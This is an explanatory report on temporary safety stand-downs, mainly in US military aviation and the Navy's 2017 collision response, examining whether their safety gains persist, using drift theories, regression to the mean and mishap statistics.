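# Temporary Safety Stand-Downs and Whether Their Gains Last

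## What a safety stand-down is and how its effect can be measured

A safety stand-down is a planned, time-limited halt to normal work for safety review, training or repair. Armed forces also call it a safety pause or an operational pause. A grounding is an order that keeps a type of aircraft or spacecraft from flying until stated conditions are met. In a code freeze, a software team stops shipping changes, usually to repair faults. Mines, building sites and a nuclear weapons laboratory have also stopped work for similar reasons. In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic paused training.

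Stopping work is expensive, and the case for it depends on whether safety improvements last after the normal schedule resumes. That is hard to judge because the pressures that produced the hazards usually return with the work, and serious accidents are rare enough that their number can drop sharply by chance.

### How stoppages differ

Halts can last from a day to years. After two crashes in four days, the commander of US naval air forces had all non-deployed Navy aviation units stand down on 26 October 2020, according to the U.S. Navy's announcement. After losing Columbia in February 2003, NASA did not fly the Space Shuttle again until July 2005.

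The way a halt ends matters at least as much as its length. After a one-day stand-down, squadrons can fly the next morning whether or not anybody has found a fault. A halt with exit criteria lasts until the organisation can show that certain conditions hold, for example that a redesigned part has passed its tests. NASA faced a list of this kind after the Columbia accident and had to respond to many of the investigators' recommendations before returning to flight, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts in *System Effects*. Criteria alone can still leave the operator to judge whether it has met them while under pressure to resume on schedule. An independent gatekeeper, such as an aviation regulator, can refuse permission to resume.

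Stand-downs also differ in what people do during them. In *Safety Standdowns Aren't Working*, Carl Forsling (2016) draws on his experience of running a command's safety programmes to describe the lightest version, in which a few hundred people sit in a room and listen to talks on topics such as tool control, thunderstorms, drink-driving and Christmas lights. In heavier versions, staff repair equipment, engineers redesign it, or leaders change who reports to whom.

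An event called a stand-down does not always involve stopping work. The US submarine force once ordered an "operational stand-down" after two accidents, but MarineLink reported that normal operations would continue while commanders had a week to review past and planned voyages.

Long stand-downs also tend to differ from short ones in how they end and what is done during them. A two-year grounding usually includes redesign and ends when set criteria are met, while a one-day halt usually consists of a talk and ends on a set date. When their results differ, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the length, the conditions for ending or the engineering.

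### Why gains might fade

Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard because earlier ones did no visible harm. Vaughan drew the concept from NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The process starts when engineers examine a small departure from the standard and accept it for reasons that look sound at the time. If nothing bad follows, the decision becomes a precedent, and people compare the next departure with the last one they accepted instead of with the original standard. Meanwhile, people take warning signs less seriously. Some signs are mixed, because a clean flight follows a damaged one and the problem seems solved. Some are weak, because the circumstances were so odd that nobody expects them again. Others appear so often that they look like the machine's normal behaviour. Staff who have defended a decision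 in front of colleagues find it harder to reverse, and newcomers learn that this is how things are done. All this can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and Vaughan writes that people at NASA took comfort from having followed every one.

A stand-down can interrupt this sequence by sending people back to the original standard. But each uneventful day after work resumes is new evidence that a shortcut is harmless. Vaughan similarly writes that attention usually surges after an accident, then daily work draws it elsewhere and old habits and structures return. She adds that nobody can know how far this was true of NASA, where budget decisions in Washington also undid some of the reforms.

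Vaughan's account concerns what people come to believe. The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a model of drift that requires no change of belief. It treats everyday practice as a point in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, and staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident. Managers move practice away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move it away from the second by saving effort. Both pressures push it towards the third. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules, but the two pressures make practice drift towards the third boundary over time.

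People cannot see the boundary of safe operation, so they do not stop at it. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so a breach of one layer usually has no visible effect. How close one person comes to the boundary also depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetables each made sense locally, but no one making them could see how they combined. The boundary is still difficult to locate. In software, Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as how effort is divided, and that the parts keep changing as engineers rebuild the system.

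In Rasmussen's model, a safety campaign pushes against the two pressures that move practice toward the boundary of safe work, and it works only for as long as somebody keeps pushing. A day of talks therefore moves practice back from the boundary but leaves both pressures unchanged. Rasmussen also had little faith in wider safety margins, because people adapt to those too. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

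Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, used a computer model to simulate pressures of this kind in a generic organisation over 36 months. In one run, the workload fluctuated randomly around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and managers responded to incidents by enforcing the rules. Around month 20, a busy spell set off a slow decline. Staff skipped safety steps, so tasks took less time, and the organisation gradually adjusted its staffing to the shorter times, which left too few hours to follow every rule. When the modellers instead set staffing at the level that full compliance requires, incidents fell and stayed low, although each person completed fewer tasks. Even extremely effective learning from incidents lost almost all its benefit when production took priority.

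The modellers assumed that production pressure erodes compliance, so the simulation cannot prove that it does. The useful result is that compliance eroded without a crisis or a rise in average workload.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) studied 146 pharmaceutical companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). After an error, companies filed fewer patent applications, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution declined over time, which the researchers attributed to staff turnover, long spells without an error, reorganisation, investors and new executives.

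Patents and trial papers show what a company focuses on, which is only an indirect measure of how safe its drugs are. The shock here was also an error rather than a halt to work. Even so, the fading appears across an industry, whereas most accounts of it rest on one notorious organisation. Controlled experiments on short periods of scrutiny can test it more directly.

### Why gains might last

Rasmussen's slopes act on behaviour and have much less effect on a redesigned part, which stays redesigned when the schedule tightens. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to permanently fix any problem that clearly threatened to bring a shuttle down, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. NASA put off fixing the ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

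A halt can also give people time that normal work does not. In a statement quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Swift tells 7th Fleet sailors to focus on fundamentals during operational pause*, Admiral Scott Swift, then commander of the US Pacific Fleet, argued that continuous operations cause basic skills to atrophy. On this view, the uninterrupted schedule is itself the hazard, and a halt helps by interrupting it.

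A safety stand-down is similar to stopping a plant for maintenance. Running the plant harder raises output at once, so taking a failing machine down for repair looks unnecessary, but later breakdowns use up time that staff could have spent on upkeep. A forced stop can reverse this pattern because repaired machines break down less, and staff can spend the hours saved on further repairs. Repenning and Sterman, in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, studied one firm's attempts to improve two of its core processes and concluded that the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the benefits was critical to success. If they are right, a manager who judges a stand-down by the next month's figures may abandon it just before its benefits appear.

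The two expectations can be reconciled. If both mechanisms are real, gains that depend on vigilance should fade, while gains that people build into equipment, staffing or someone's power to say no should last longer. Cases can contradict this prediction, but Vaughan's own material gives a reason to read them cautiously. A second accident draws attention to every reform that failed, while the accidents that other reforms prevented leave no record.

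### Measuring persistence

Persistence is the share of an initial improvement that is still present a stated time after work resumes:

persistence at time *t* = gain remaining at time *t* ÷ initial gain

Suppose inspectors find 40 faults per 100 aircraft before a stand-down, 10 just after it and 31 a year later. The initial gain is 30 faults and the remaining gain is 9, so persistence at one year is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A figure above 100% would mean the improvement had grown, and a negative figure would mean there were more faults than before the stand-down.

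The ratio does not show the size of the gain, so keeping 90% of a trivial improvement may matter less than keeping 30% of a large one. The ratio also depends on the baseline, which should be the number of faults that inspectors would have found without the halt. If faults were already falling by five a year, the baseline after a year is 35, the remaining gain is 4, and persistence drops to 13%.

Calculating it takes at least two measurements after the halt, and organisations have to plan for the later one. SAFTENG's *Now that the “safety stand-downs” have ended, what now?* is by a former facility manager who had to devise both a short-term and a long-term measure for every stand-down.

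### How luck imitates success

Accident counts are also hard to interpret because organisations tend to order stand-downs after unusually bad periods. An ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nothing has changed, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

A fleet that averages ten serious accidents a year averages 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83, a month. If the accidents happen at random and independently of one another, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare random events, and the probability of three or more in a given month is about 5.2%. The chance that at least one month in a year reaches three is 1 − 0.9477¹², or about 47.5%. Nearly half of all years will therefore contain a month that looks like a sign of trouble, even with no change in the underlying danger.

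Now suppose the commander orders a stand-down after a month with three accidents, and it has no effect. The expected number of accidents for the next month is still 0.83, which is 72% lower than three.

Persistence calculated from these figures is misleading, because a stand-down that had no effect would appear to have a large and permanent one. Later months will also average 0.83 accidents. Compared with the bad month, the stand-down therefore appears to have prevented 2.17 accidents a month at first and the same number a year later, which gives a persistence of 100%.

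Road engineers face the same problem because they choose dangerous sites for treatment. FHWA, the US highway agency, warns that a site with an unusually high accident count would probably have fewer accidents in the next period even without treatment. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues measured this effect at intersections over three years in which no one applied a safety measure, and found that it was almost 9% for injury crashes and 37% for the most severe ones. Stand-downs usually follow severe, rare accidents.

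Such counts can change quickly, as they did in naval aviation. Military Times' *Navy aviation orders one day stand down following several mishaps* (2020) reported that fiscal year 2020 was the first without an aviation-related death since the Navy began keeping track in 1922. The October 2020 stand-down came less than four weeks into the next fiscal year.

An earlier case is harder to judge. *Safety Climate Assessment in Naval Reserve Aviation Maintenance Operations* (Oneto, 1999) reports that in 1996 naval aviation had 17 Class A mishaps, the military's most serious accident category, within 75 days. The Navy responded by setting up a board to reduce human error, and in 1997 it recorded its lowest mishap rate ever. Oneto credits the board's approach, but a quieter year was likely anyway after such a cluster. A record low is stronger evidence that the board helped than a return to the average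 would be, but the mishap rate had been halving every decade since the 1950s, so new record lows were to be expected.

The long decline is far better evidence. Naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996. In between, the Navy introduced angled flight decks, standard procedures for flying and maintenance, and dedicated squadrons to train replacement crews. A fall that long and steep is not due to luck. But aircraft technology also improved over those decades, so these figures can't be used to work out how much each change contributed.

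### What better evidence looks like

The most direct remedy is to compare the units that stopped with similar units that had an equally bad spell and did not stop. If both groups improve by the same amount, the halt added nothing. An order that stops a whole service at once leaves no units for this comparison. The October 2020 order covered only non-deployed units, so deployed units could serve as a control, though an imperfect one because they fly different missions under different conditions.

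Longer records also help, but slowly. Suppose a stand-down cuts the imaginary fleet's accidents by 30%, from ten a year to seven. A fleet with no improvement would still have seven or fewer in 22% of years, so one good year proves little. Over three years, the fleet would have about 21 accidents instead of the expected 30, and chance alone would produce a total that low only about 5% of the time. But the total would be 21 only if the gain lasted all three years, and whether such gains last is still in dispute.

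The Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* recommends both remedies and adds a third, the empirical Bayes method, which corrects the baseline. This method estimates a unit's true accident rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average of similar units. If similar squadrons average two accidents a year, one squadron has just had six, and its own record deserves a quarter of the weight, the forecast for its next year is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6, or three. Its accidents should therefore halve even without a stand-down, and only a result below three counts in favour of the stand-down. The more the squadrons' true accident rates differ, the more weight each one's own record should get.

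The trigger for a stand-down also affects how believable a later fall in mishaps is. One 24-hour Navy stand-down followed a rise over several years in Class C mishaps, which involve lesser damage and injuries. Inside Defense's *Navy air boss orders 24 hour squadron stand down* gave the rate as 9.86 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2012 and 20.25 in fiscal 2017. These mishaps are much more common than crashes, and a doubling over five years is less likely to be a fluke than three crashes in a month, so a later fall would be easier to believe.

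Organisations can also measure things that happen more often than accidents, such as overdue repairs, skipped checks, hours of training and the number of qualified people on a shift. Rear Admiral John Meier, quoted in Seapower's *Naval Aviation Holds 2nd Annual Safety Summit*, judged success by whether safeguards were in place rather than by a spell without accidents. Such measures yield usable numbers within weeks, and an auditor can repeat them a year later. But hazard reports may rise after a stand-down either because conditions are worse or because staff are more willing to report, and a completed checklist is weak evidence that anybody did the check.

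## One-day stand-downs in US military aviation

US commanders have repeatedly paused flights for about a day after a run of crashes so that aircrew and mechanics can concentrate on safety. Lieutenant General Jon Davis, the Marine Corps' deputy commandant for aviation, ordered a Marine pause in August 2016. General James McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered an Army-wide stand-down in April 2023. Eglin Air Force Base in Florida held its own stand-down in May 2020 after its pilots crashed an F-35 and an F-22 within five days, according to Audacy's *Will ‘safety pauses’ help stop military aviation training deaths?* (2020).

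Forsling writes that some commands use the stand-down to finish unrelated annual training, such as information security and absentee voting, while others hold discussion groups about the unit's weaknesses. In his own command, he gave pilots elaborate simulator scenarios and put mechanics into small groups, but he concluded that the format had limited benefits.

Forsling is critical of stand-downs, but official sources also describe them as mainly review and discussion. The Navy wanted its October 2020 stand-down to give leaders time to focus on reducing risk. The Army National Guard told its units in 2024 to review safety policies and procedures. Audacy found no sweeping changes announced after the Eglin pause.

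### Halts to inspect the aircraft

Other halts are meant to check whether the aircraft is safe. On 12 May 2026 a T-38 Talon, a training jet from Columbus Air Force Base in Mississippi, crashed in rural Alabama. The Air Force stopped all T-38 flights a week later while a Safety Investigation Board examined the crash. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force returns T-38 Talon to flight status while crash investigation continues* that on 29 May inspectors were still working through the fleet, but the service expected jets to start flying again within days. The jets could return after inspection, even if investigators had not found the cause of the crash.

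The Army's grounding of the Apache attack helicopter in August 2026, after a deadly crash in Texas, is harder to classify. A memo set the grounding to end in the week of 17 August, according to *Army's Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week* (Novelly, 2026). Three months earlier the Army had confirmed a transmission problem on its Apaches, but an official told Novelly that it played no part in the crash. If so, repairing the transmissions would remove a hazard but not the cause of the crash.

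An inspection may lead to a lasting repair, but it does much less about fatigue or poor judgement, which are the usual subjects of a one-day stand-down. Too little time has passed since flying resumed after the two 2026 halts to show whether either helped. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows* that by late July 2026, accidents across the services had already passed the total for 2025.

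### The Navy and Marine Corps figures

The longest public record covers naval aviation. The table gives the number of Class A aviation mishaps in each fiscal year (October to September). The figures up to 2025 come from Naval Safety Command (2026), and those for 2026 come from Amelia Walsh's *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Navy | Marine Corps | Halt during the year |
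|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 9 | Marine pause, August 2016 |
| 2017 | 13 | 12 | |
| 2018 | 12 | 6 | |
| 2019 | 8 | 8 | |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | |
| 2021 | 13 | 1 | Navy stand-down, October 2020 |
| 2022 | 15 | 8 | Navy and Marine pause, June 2022 |
| 2023 | 7 | 6 | |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 | |
| 2025 | 12 | 5 | |
| 2026 | 16 | 6 | |

In August 2016, after several mishaps in a few weeks, the Marines paused flights of non-deployed aircraft for 24 hours. They had nine Class A mishaps in fiscal year 2016, which was nearly over, and 12 in 2017, so there was no initial gain to preserve. The rise does not show that the pause did harm, because a service that averages nine a year would have 12 or more in about 20% of years by chance. The count fell to six in 2018. Whether the pause appears to have worked therefore depends on whether 2016 is compared with 2017 or 2018.

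The Navy's stand-down of October 2020 is easier to compare with the annual figures because it came early in a fiscal year. Navy mishaps rose from 10 in fiscal 2020 to 13 in 2021 and 15 in 2022, but these totals include drones and accidents on the ground. Flight mishaps in crewed aircraft, which are closer to the usual meaning of a crash, stayed at nine in 2020 and 2021 and reached 10 in 2022. Neither measure improved in the year after the stand-down. The command's yearly counts do not separate the deployed squadrons, which were exempt, from the rest.

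The pause of June 2022, which followed another run of crashes, looks much better at first. The two services together had 23 Class A mishaps that fiscal year, 13 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The initial gain was ten fewer mishaps a year than in 2022. Six of those ten remained after three years and one after four, so persistence was 60% and then 10%.

That calculation overstates the effect of the pause, because 2022 was an unusually bad year and some improvement was likely anyway. Over the previous six years, the two services had averaged about 17.2 mishaps a year. The 2023 total was only 4.2 below that average, the difference had almost vanished by 2025, and the 2026 total was nearly five above the average. If the underlying danger had stayed at its earlier level, chance alone would have produced 13 or fewer mishaps in a year about 19% of the time, and 25 or fewer over two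 consecutive years about 6% of the time. The two quiet years may therefore reflect a real improvement, but it did not last, and nothing in the figures links it to the pause.

### The rise in 2025 and 2026

The Navy's aviation accidents probably increased much less in fiscal 2025 than news reports in late 2025 suggested. PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reported a 75% rise in the Navy's Class A aviation mishaps, from eight in fiscal 2024 to 14 in fiscal 2025. Naval Safety Command's November statistics (2025) also listed 14 for 2025, but they listed nine for 2024, eight of which involved crewed aircraft. The command later cut the 2025 figure to 12, which reduces the increase to a third. The Navy averaged 10.7 Class A mishaps a year over the decade, and at that rate it would have 12 or more in almost 40% of years.

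The pseudonymous naval blogger CDR Salamander, in *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, argued at the time that the figures were "worthy of concern" but probably did not show a systemic problem. The rate of crewed flight mishaps was just above the upper limit of the range marked on the command's charts. He suspected that particular types of aircraft were responsible and wanted figures for each type. The rate was later revised from 1.62 to 1.46 per 100,000 flight hours, which supports his caution, but it was still well above the ten-year average of 1.00. Everstine (2025), in *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*, reported that the commander of the Navy's air forces was pushing to reduce it.

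The 12 accidents, which Naval Safety Command (2025) summarizes in a line each, had little in common. Three helicopters had hard landings, a training jet's engine failed as it came in to land, and a fighter's engine was damaged while mechanics were running it on the ground. An F/A-18F was lost, allegedly to friendly fire. A day of discussion might help prevent hard landings, but it seems much less likely to prevent an engine failure.

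The Navy's mishap total reached 16 in fiscal 2026, the most since 2014, when it had 17. The year's losses included a fighter and a helicopter that crashed separately into the South China Sea in October 2025 and two EA-18G Growlers that crashed at an airshow the following May. By 25 August the Navy had 2.12 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, up from 1.63 by the same date a year earlier. The counts and rates imply that it had flown slightly fewer hours than in the same period a year earlier, so more flying does not explain the total.

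However, there were 11 crewed flight mishaps in 2025 and again in 2026. The increase in the total came entirely from ground accidents, which rose from one to three, and drone mishaps, which rose from none to two. Both years still had more crewed flight mishaps than any other year since at least 2016.

Combat deployments may explain part of the problem. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that several of the 2025 accidents happened aboard the carrier Truman during operations in the Red Sea. Steve Walsh (2026), in *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air*, tied many of the worst incidents of 2026 to ships deployed to conflicts. If so, the one-day orders have had a serious gap, because the Marine pause of 2016 and the Navy stand-down of 2020 both exempted deployed units, which could not easily stop flying and were probably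 under the most pressure.

The definition of a Class A mishap also makes comparisons over many years unreliable. An accident qualifies if it causes at least $2.5 million in damage, even if nobody is hurt. As aircraft parts become more expensive, the same damage is more likely to reach that threshold. Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* reports that the Navy's safety centre gave this as one reason for an earlier rise in mishaps. Some of the increase since 2016 may therefore reflect higher prices. Prices do not affect the number of deaths, but there are too few deaths to measure the effect of a one-day stand-down.

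### The Army and the National Guard

The Army stood down in April 2023 after two mid-air collisions killed 12 soldiers. Service-wide orders like this were rare, but a large part of the Army stopped flying again less than a year later. A Utah National Guard Apache crashed on 12 February 2024, and a fatal crash of a Mississippi Guard Apache followed on 23 February. Three days later, Lieutenant General Jon Jensen, director of the Army National Guard, paused flights across all 54 states and territories. *National Guard orders aviation safety pause after Apache crashes* (Winkie, 2024) reports that his announcement set no length for the pause. The Army had not yet disclosed the cause of either crash, so units were reviewing their procedures without knowing which, if any, had failed.

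The accident figures offer little evidence that the 2023 stand-down reduced mishaps. In fiscal 2024, which began about five months later, the Army had its highest rate of flight mishaps in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. The services together had 54 Class A flight and ground mishaps that year, the most since 2018. PBS reported that the Apache's Class A rate was about 4.5 times its 2020 rate, though 2020 may have been an unusually safe year for the aircraft.

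The Guard's pause came almost five months into fiscal 2024, so the annual figure mixes accidents from before and after it. The magazine found signs of improvement in 2025, when the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade. The Air Force had its worst flight mishap rate in a decade the year before, so a swing of this size can evidently happen in a service that neither order covered.

### What researchers have studied

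No study in this literature isolates the effect of a stand-down. When Audacy asked in 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had not examined whether safety pauses work. In a 2018 report on aviation mishaps, it had found that the Defense Department did not collect standardised mishap data and that the services did not agree on how to report causes. Cary Russell, who directed the office's work on defence capabilities, said nobody could do the analysis without the data.

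Oneto's thesis describes four decades of safety measures, but its own research was a survey in which 439 reserve maintenance staff from three aircraft communities rated 35 statements on a five-point scale. Attitudes to safety were favourable and did not differ significantly between the groups, though staff worried about low staffing and about communication breaking down when too few people had too much to do. Oneto's chart of the long fall in naval accidents marks only lasting measures, such as crew-coordination training and squadron safety programmes, and no stand-downs.

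A larger study tested a campaign that, like a stand-down, relied on leaders' attention. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, challenged the services to halve their mishap rates within two years. None did, and some rates rose. To meet the goal, the Navy promoted leadership practices that it expected to improve the safety climate, meaning how seriously people in a unit believe the unit takes safety. *Leadership and Safety Climate in High-Risk Military Organizations* (Adamshick, 2007), a Maryland dissertation, analysed 20,000 survey responses collected over five years from Navy and Marine F/A-18 squadrons and found little correlation between the practices and a better climate.

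Adamshick then studied four Navy squadrons at Oceana in Virginia and did find unit programmes and leadership qualities that went with a better climate, along with preliminary evidence that climate affects safety performance. He therefore concluded that the Navy had chosen the wrong ways to influence leadership, not that leadership is irrelevant. His evidence comes mostly from survey responses about one type of aircraft, and a correlation cannot show what would have happened without the campaign. The study also provides no direct evidence about a single day without flying.

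*Hornet Mishaps on the Rise* (Fairleigh, 2005) compared the two naval services in fiscal 2004, the first full year of the campaign, with the year before. The Navy's Class A flight mishap rate fell from 2.28 to 1.14 per 100,000 flight hours, the 50 percent cut Rumsfeld wanted. The Marine Corps faced the same demand, but its rate rose from 2.91 to 5.20. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, the Navy's drop is weak evidence that the demand worked.

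The programme with the best evidence was an ongoing one. In 1998 the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center at Fallon in Nevada, where carrier air wings practise advanced combat operations, had a spike in Class A flight mishaps. Staff reviewed past accidents with a system that classifies human errors, then adopted a broad plan based on operational risk management, in which crews identify and weigh the hazards of a task before they begin it. Belland, Olsen and Lawry (2010), in *Carrier Air Wing Mishap Reduction Using a Human Factors Classification System*, compared the ten years before the programme with the ten years after.

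The mishap rate fell by a statistically significant 84% at Fallon and by 21% in the rest of the fleet, where the change was not significant. Fallon's rate was therefore about a fifth of what it would have been if it had followed the fleet's trend (0.16 / 0.79 = 0.20).

Fallon also had far more room to improve. The percentages imply that its rate fell from about 23 to 3.7, while the fleet's fell from about 3 to 2.4. The researchers did not assign units to the programme at random, and it began because of a spike, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway. This is less of a concern with ten years of data before and after the programme began than it would be with one year of each, and the fleet provides at least a rough control. Belland and his colleagues could not say which parts of the plan mattered, but they measured a gain over a decade, which nobody has done for a one-day stand-down.

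### The dispute over their value

Forsling calls most stand-downs "window dressing". He thinks senior officers order them because they have to be seen to act and have no better idea. He argues that people form safe habits through hundreds of hours of realistic training, which costs money the services lack, and that a day in an auditorium cannot replace it. The repeated orders are only weak evidence for this criticism, because a measure can work and still need repeating, as a flu vaccine does. The relevant question is how many accidents there would have been without the pauses.

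A stronger objection is that a day of review leaves the causes of many accidents untouched. Fairleigh, then a Marine captain, blamed short tours, fatigue and poor management of training. A new Hornet aviator needed about 18 months to qualify for combat and could then expect only another six to 18 months in the squadron. The risk of an accident through pilot error fell after 500 or 600 hours in the aircraft, which took around two years to accumulate. Many aviators therefore moved on soon after they became safer pilots and more useful instructors. They also commonly deployed three times in three years. A commander can discuss these problems during a stand-down, but only the people who control postings and deployments can fix them.

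Complaints about training have continued after several of the stand-downs. The only survivor of a deadly Army helicopter crash told Gliha and Freeman in 2026 that critical gaps remained.

Critics also point out that pilots who do not fly lose skill. This is a fair worry about long halts, but it matters much less for a one-day pause. Fairleigh cites a Marine goal of 12 to 15 flights a month for each aviator, nine of them for the aviator's own training. At that pace, an aviator misses about half a flight in a one-day pause and four or five in a ten-day grounding. One reader of CDR Salamander's post, a graduate of the Navy's accident school, wrote that their daughter, a rescue helicopter pilot, flew only once during a 42-day government shutdown. The reader expected such lost practice to lead to accidents.

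Commanders tend to make modest claims for stand-downs. Jensen said the Guard's aim was to have crews "prepared as well as possible for whatever they’re asked to do". Vice Admiral Kenneth Whitesell, who ordered the Navy's 2020 stand-down, presented it as time for leaders to work on risk. Neither promised a specific drop in accidents. Leaders could also use a pause to investigate and properly record the causes of recent mishaps, which would help supply the data that Russell found missing.

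The accident figures cannot rule out a small benefit, such as one prevented crash. The Navy averaged 10.7 Class A mishaps a year over the decade to 2025, and chance alone makes such a count vary by about 3.3 in a typical year. Preventing one crash would more than justify the loss of half a flight per pilot, but the effect would be too small to detect in the annual total. A large and lasting reduction would be much easier to see, and the naval record since 2016 does not show one.

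## The US Navy's pause after the 2017 ship collisions

The US Navy's fleet-wide pause in August 2017 is much better documented than the orders to stop flying, which left little evidence beyond accident counts. Two reviews examined the collisions that prompted the pause, and government auditors were still following the reforms in 2026.

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the Philippine container ship ACX Crystal collided off Japan. Seven sailors died, according to Professional Mariner. On 21 August another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors and injuring five. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress that the McCain collision was the Navy's fourth significant accident at sea in a year.

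### The one-day pause

Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, ordered the pause within hours of the McCain collision. Dickstein (2017), in *CNO orders Navy-wide pause, broad review after 2nd Pacific collision*, reported that commanders were to review safety fundamentals and check that crews followed proper procedures. The pause was to last one day, which each command could choose within a period of a couple of weeks, according to WTKR's *US Navy plans 1-day operational pause following warship collisions* (2017). The fleet therefore never stopped all at once, and the pause had no exit criteria.

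On 27 September Admiral Phil Davidson, the head of US Fleet Forces Command, sent commanders guidance, published in USNI News' *Document* (2017). Much of it restated good practice. Crews should plan and debrief each task, know their equipment thoroughly, watch for fatigue and remember that "can-do does not mean must-do or should-do".

Davidson also gave orders that applied after the day itself. The bridge and the combat information centre, where sailors track nearby vessels with sensors, had to keep a shared picture of the traffic around the ship. In busy waters under his command, ships had to broadcast their position so that merchant vessels could see them. Before a deployment, senior officers had to test each crew in a simulator on navigating congested waters, and crews that fell short would get more training. Commands without a system for reporting near misses had to set one up.

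But Davidson put off "systemic changes" until he had finished a separate review of the causes, and by then ships had long since resumed their schedules.

### What the two reviews found

Richardson had announced that review on the same day as the pause. Davidson's team of 33 spent 60 days examining training, command oversight and navigation equipment, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases Post-Collision Review* (2017). In its Comprehensive Review, which the Navy released on 2 November, the team cited numerous failings by the Fitzgerald's leaders and the sailors on watch. They had not followed sound navigational practice, used their navigational tools properly or responded effectively in the crisis. The team also found significant gaps in the wider system.

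Navy Secretary Richard Spencer commissioned the Strategic Readiness Review to get a broader account. Michael Bayer, chairman of the Defense Business Board, and Gary Roughead, a retired admiral and former Chief of Naval Operations, led the review. Defense News (2017) noted that the group included no serving admirals. *Navy in 30-Year Decline; Overhaul Needed, SecNav Review Finds* (2017) reports that the reviewers traced the decline to the end of the Cold War. According to the U.S. Navy's (2018) summary for Congress, they concluded that leaders had gradually accepted greater risk to accomplish their missions and had relaxed safety standards to meet operational and fiscal demands.

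Before a ship deploys, its crew should train and earn certifications showing that it can safely do tasks such as navigation. If commanders need the ship sooner, they can shorten the training or send the ship out with a certification missing or too few sailors. At a U.S. House hearing on the two reviews, one member said that increased operational demand had made gaps in crewing, training and certification necessary. The Navy also found that overwork and fatigue had contributed to the collisions.

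This is the kind of drift that Rasmussen and Vaughan described, and the reviewers called it "normalization of deviation". It is unusually well documented because the Navy keeps records of crew numbers and certifications, whereas accounts of drift often depend on people's memories of what they believed.

The account still has weaknesses, because people who look for a long decline after 17 deaths are likely to find one, and a three-decade trend cannot explain why two fatal collisions happened in one summer. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* objected instead that the reviewers' vague, impersonal language excused the senior leaders responsible. The reviewers did want more than punishment for individual mistakes. They called for independent checks to guard against further drift, in a passage that The Maritime Executive quotes.

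### Training, crews and sleep

A Navy oversight committee gathered 117 recommendations from the two reviews and several other reports. In the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019), the committee called its work "far from complete".

Training improved first. The Navy made significant progress in training crews to standard before they deployed, according to a GAO summary on RallyPoint. Two fleet commanders also told a House committee that they had stopped deployments of ships that were not ready, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Officials Say Service Is 6,200 Sailors Short For At-Sea Billets*. Refusing to send a ship is a stronger safeguard than a reminder to be careful, although these commanders were checking their own fleets.

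GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the average shortfall in the surface fleet's enlisted crews grew over four years, from 8% of required positions before the collisions to 15% three years after them. Internal reports understated the problem because the Navy had been comparing its crews with the positions it had funded instead of the larger number its workload studies called for.

The Navy introduced a fatigue policy in 2017, but only 14% of officers in GAO's 2020 survey had slept at least seven hours a day on their latest deployment. Military Times (2021) reported that officers also described "cultural resistance" to the new practices.

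The table also includes average sleep figures from GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023). Its later figures on sailor shortages come from Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*, NOSI's *At-Sea Billet Gaps Rise to 22,000 for E1-E4 Sailors, CNP Says* (2024) and a blog post, Navy Matters' *Billet Gaps* (2026).

| Date | Crewing | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 8% of required enlisted positions empty (surface fleet) | |
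| 2020 | 15% empty in September (surface fleet) | 67% of officers slept five hours or less a day |
| March 2023 | | Sailors in the surface fleet averaged 5.25 hours a day |
| Late 2023 | Nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors short (carriers, surface ships and attack submarines) | |
| January 2024 | 22,000 jobs at sea empty (junior ranks only) | |
| December 2025 | 20,683 jobs at sea empty; 88.2% of operational sea-duty jobs filled | |

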